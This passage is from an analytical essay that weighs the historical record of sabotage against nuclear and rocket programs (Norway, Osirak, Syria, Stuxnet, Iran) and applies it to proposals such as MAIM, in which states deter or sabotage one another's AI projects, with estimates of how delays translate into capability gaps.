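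Slack explains why some heavy damage caused little or no delay. In April 2021 Iran had about a year's supply of the uranium that the damaged plant made, and in 1943 the V-2 was not ready to be produced at its factory. No case can contradict this explanation, because slack is part of the definition of program delay. Attackers can measure slack in some cases but not in others. The IAEA published Iran's stock every quarter, so anyone could have estimated the slack. British experts in 1943 greatly overestimated the V-2's weight and could hardly have judged its schedule.

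Dependence on outside suppliers may explain why Syria never replaced its North Korean reactor and why Egypt's rocket program declined as its German engineers left. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that a strike can stigmatize a program and frighten suppliers away, as when France refused to help Iraq again. But Iraq found other suppliers. Losing a supplier seems to matter most when the target lacks the skill to use a substitute.

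Surviving knowledge helps explain why Iraq rebuilt after 1981 and Iran rebuilt after each act of sabotage, but a state must also want to rebuild. Most of Iraq's scientists were still there after 1991, yet Reiter cites the American investigators' 2004 report, which found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program after the Gulf War. Saddam's government wanted the UN to lift its sanctions.

Repeated attacks worked in Norway, where the supply recovered after the first successful attack but later ones cut it off. But Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew through more than a decade of sabotage. Repetition also fails if the attacker does not know where to aim. In 1991 the coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological sites. According to a US government audit quoted by Reiter, they hit "only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets".

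The target's reaction can determine whether an attack causes any delay. Saddam gave his scientists a clear mandate after the 1981 raid, and Iran began enriching to 60 percent within a week of the 2021 explosion. Money may have been a small part of Iraq's reaction. Hymans says Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years, a tenth of what the defector Khidhir Hamza claimed. That is about $8 million a month, only a third more than the estimated $6 million a month before the raid. Better organization and the scientists' anger at the raid may have mattered more.

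Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis in the Belfer Center's 2011 brief implies that attacks push advanced programs toward a bomb. She already knew the outcomes in Norway, Iraq and Syria, so only later events can test the hypothesis. Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment fits it, but Iran's behavior since June 2025 does not clearly fit, because there is still no public sign that it has rushed to build a weapon.

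On this evidence, slack in the target program and the target's reaction explain the most about the results of sabotage. Together they account for the attacks that did great damage but caused little delay, and for those that may have backfired.

### Missing cases and chosen targets

Fuhrmann lists several attacks that states planned or seriously considered and then dropped. Egypt considered bombing Israel's reactor in 1967, the Soviet Union considered bombing a South African plant in the 1970s, and India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. All five targets acquired nuclear weapons. None of the four states whose programs were attacked (Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran) is known to have built one.

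The attacks alone may not explain why Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran did not build a bomb. Germany lost a world war, Iraq lost the Gulf War, Syria fell into civil war, and Iran may never have decided to build one. Attackers also prefer targets they can hit without starting a major war. A state strong enough to deter an attack, as China was, may also be better able to build a bomb, so a simple comparison of attacked and unattacked programs could overstate the effect of the attacks.

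Attacks may also get credit for failures that were likely anyway. Fuhrmann and Kreps find that attackers single out highly autocratic states, and Hymans argues that rulers who manage by fear tend to wreck their own nuclear programs. If both are right, attackers often choose programs that were already likely to fail. China and North Korea are large exceptions to this pattern.

Successful sabotage that stays secret makes the record understate the delays it caused. Stuxnet's developers wanted its damage to look like bad engineering. In 2012, Hymans cited Iran's slow progress as evidence of poor management, but Iran had by then suffered years of faulty parts and malware, so sabotage may have caused some of the delay he attributed to management.

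Failed attacks also stay hidden, as the cyberattack on North Korea did for years. If each known covert success were matched by one equally expensive failure, the cost ratios for covert attacks would double, but the conclusions about Koeberg and Stuxnet would not change.

There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Seven of the 17 rows in the table concern Iran's nuclear program, where each attack changed the conditions for the next. Fuhrmann's list of attacks up to 2007 on states without nuclear weapons covers only four countries' programs. A study of 16 attacks on so few programs contains much less information than a study of 16 independent attacks would.

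### Sabotage or a faster program

An attacker that is racing to build the same thing has another use for the money, which is to speed up its own work. If all it cares about is its lead, sabotage is the better choice only if

**months of delay to the rival per dollar > months gained by its own program per dollar**

The heavy-water campaign is the only one in the table that belonged to such a race. Israel could not have made itself safer from an Iraqi bomb by building its own weapons faster. The American bomb project cost $2 billion over roughly 40 months, or $50 million a month. Suppose that another $50 million would have brought the American bomb forward by one month, and that the raids cost the full $40 million in the table and delayed a German bomb by ten months:

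- sabotage = 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 months per million dollars
- own effort = 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02 months per million dollars
- delay needed to break even = 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 months

Under the break-even rule, sabotage costs far less than speeding up the attacker's own, much larger program, even though its delay ratio on the same figures is about 140. The delay ratio is high because it compares the cost of the attack with the rival's small budget.

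The ten-month figure is for a reactor, however, and Germany had given up on a bomb before the first raid. The raids therefore did not delay a German bomb, and the $40 million would have been better spent on the American project. But the Allies did not know Germany had given up, and on these figures the raids were worth their cost if there was at least an 8 percent chance (0.8 ÷ 10) that they would delay a German bomb by ten months.

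The delay used in the rule must be the delay that remains after the rival has reacted. Any months the attacker's own program loses to the rival's retaliation also count against the sabotage.

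## How the record is used in arguments about sabotaging AI projects

The heavy-water raids took place during a race to build the atomic bomb, and some writers now expect a similar race over AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could use the threat of sabotage to keep one another from winning it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might overpower every rival, so they expect rivals to sabotage its project before it gets there. They argue that if every state expects this, none will try to get superintelligence first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

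The proposal assumes that an AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect. The paper refers to the "relative ease" of sabotage, cites Stuxnet as a precedent, and argues that making a project safe from attack would take a lot of money and time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". That estimate is for the interruption in supply, and the delay to the program would be shorter if the target had hardware in stock or could keep working with what it had.

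Stuxnet is weak evidence that sabotaging AI projects would be easy, since it probably cost far more than the centrifuges it broke and slowed Iran's uranium enrichment only briefly.

### The replies and the authors' answers

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for RAND, an American research institute, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might attack too early because it misjudged a rival's progress. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gave up its AI program to avoid an attack would lose about as much as it would from the attack.

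Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. They acknowledge the danger of premature attacks but blame it on the race, which they think would lead to sabotage with or without their proposal. They also argue that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because it must then divert money from research to protection.

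The nuclear record supports RAND's position on deterrence. Israel showed in 1981 that it would bomb a reactor, but Syria later built one in secret anyway. Iran kept enriching uranium through more than a decade of sabotage. However, this evidence is biased toward failures of deterrence, because it would exclude any government that never started a program for fear of attack. The fallback argument, that threats force a rival to spend on protection, has some support. Iran was still finishing its replacement for the Natanz assembly hall more than five years after losing the original, but the replacement is in a tunnel that bombs might not reach.

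Other critics ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI lacks the clear red line that helped nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors with no humans involved. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that a somewhat vague red line can still deter.

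The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development, thinks the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* states that a key assumption behind such plans is that outsiders can recognize a dangerous level of progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans.

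Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes MAIM as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore stop rivals by force. The nuclear record gives reason to doubt that prediction. Fear of the military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China's program in the 1960s. In the cases covered here, no state openly bombed the program of a nuclear-armed rival. The attacks on Soviet and North Korean programs were covert, and there is only weak evidence that they caused any delay. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the successful raids on Iraq and Syria are a poor guide to what either would dare to do to the other.

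### Later proposals that draw on nuclear history

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and suggests that this may happen by default. It cites three precedents: the cyberattacks on Iran, the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program. These precedents are weak. The attacks on Iran caused a short slowdown, the Allied sabotage delayed a reactor but not a bomb, and the attack on North Korea never reached its target. Applied to AI, the three cases suggest delays from nothing to about ten months, and the longest delay came from a campaign that included open bombing.

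In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered what the United States should do if China were about to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Some coverage made intervention sound more immediate, such as Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026).

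The options in the CNAS report include strikes on data centers, according to the Chinese-language site 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post article. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, compared the task to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons, starting from the science and working out what it meant for policy. The arms analyst William Hartung said that attacking data centers over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless, because it could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

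RAND has moved in the other direction. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Karl Mueller also co-wrote RAND's 2025 reply. The new paper draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors restraint, mutual assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

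These plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, whereas RAND holds that resilience keeps the peace.

### Equipment and suppliers

Advocates of MAIM have good reason to say that AI hardware is expensive and concentrated. At Koeberg and Osirak, attackers destroyed costly equipment for a small fraction of its price. But the price of the equipment did not determine the delay. Iran lost centrifuges in April 2021, but its stockpile kept the loss from delaying its higher enrichment. How long an AI project could wait for replacements depends on how much spare computing capacity it had elsewhere, which a rival might not know.

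The argument about suppliers has mixed support. Losing a supplier seems to have stopped Syria but not Iraq, which had the skilled people to use substitutes. The United States and China have far more skilled people than Iraq ever had, so their situation is much closer to Iraq's than to Syria's. But they might still need years to develop substitutes if the hardware is as hard to make as Hendrycks and Khoja believe.

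### Visible buildings and hidden progress

Data centers are easy to find and may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. If they are too large and hot to put underground, their owners cannot use the defense that best protected German rockets and Iranian centrifuges. This is the strongest reason to think an AI project would be easier to stop than a nuclear one.

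An attacker needs to know what a rival project has achieved as well as where it is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections and other forms of verification could help, and that poor visibility is a danger in any race. Stokes conceded that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organized to steal technical secrets. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable.

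The historical record supports Arnold. The British knew the heavy-water plant in detail but did not know whether Germany was trying to build a bomb, and outsiders missed most of Iraq's enrichment work in the 1980s. A state relying on MAIM would need better intelligence than this, about a program that might change faster than the state's intelligence reports.

### Knowledge and copies

After the raid on Osirak and after each attack in Iran, enough skilled people remained to continue the work. There is no obvious reason why AI researchers would lose their expertise faster than nuclear scientists, and a delay of a few months is far too short for it to disappear.

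AI projects differ more from weapons programs in what they produce. A trained model is a set of numbers that its owner can copy and store in several places, so the owner can lose a data center without losing the model. The nearest nuclear parallel is Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, though Iran could not copy it. Most of the centrifuges' work had gone into that uranium, which seems to have outlasted them.

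Programs can also advance by copying work from other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI developers as so lax that well-resourced states could get their information, and CNAS recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. The centrifuge design that A. Q. Khan stole gave Iran a start it could not easily have made alone. If a delayed AI project can steal a rival's model, it may catch up before its own equipment is repaired.

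### The target's reaction

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects learn to resist covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Israel's conflicts with Iraq and Iran both moved from covert to open attacks. Other causes contributed in both cases, but neither sabotage campaign removed the demand for an air strike.

Sabotaged AI projects may speed up less in response than Iraq's nuclear program did after the raid on Osirak. Iraq had neglected its program, which left plenty of room to speed up. An AI developer already working at full speed has less room, so it would probably recover less of the lost time. But a government that had left AI to private companies might respond by taking over the effort and giving it far more money.

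### What a delay is worth in a fast field

Three months matter more when a technology is changing quickly. The research group METR measures AI progress by time horizon: the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found this length doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of them in software. If one project stops and its rival continues at that pace, the gap between them is

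**capability gap = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month delay puts the rival ahead by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8, and a six-month delay by a factor of about 3.2. Suppose both projects can handle tasks of 27 hours, the highest figure METR reports for public models. The rival could handle tasks of about 48 hours after three months and about 86 hours after six. The table shows how much the result depends on the pace of progress. The two-year row represents a hypothetical slow-moving field.

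| Doubling time | Gap after 1 month | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7.2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.2 |

The delay is also large compared with the gap between the competitors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads China by a matter of months, so a three-month delay like the one from Stuxnet could erase much of that lead. The same delay made little difference to the gap between Iran and the United States, which had built its first bomb six decades before.

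The estimate of the doubling time is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so a three-month gap would mean a ratio of about 1.7 to 1.9 between the two projects' time horizons. The time horizons themselves were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this error doesn't change the ratio if it affects both projects equally.

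It is less clear that this pace holds outside such tests. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If real research abilities double half as fast as METR's measure, they grow by a factor of only 1.8 during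 a six-month delay.

The pace of AI progress can also rise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR report which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. A project that loses its computers in such a period also loses the AI that was speeding up its work, so an estimate that assumes a fixed doubling time could understate the harm.

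The formula also assumes that the target makes no progress during the delay and that the attacker loses nothing. A target with other data centers would keep improving, and one that retaliated could slow the attacker. If both lost three months, the gap between them would stay the same, but a third country might gain on both.

Finally, a 1.8-fold difference in task length does not mean a 1.8-fold difference in military or economic strength. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to apply it, at a reasonable cost, to tasks that bring wealth or power. That could take longer than the delay caused by the sabotage.
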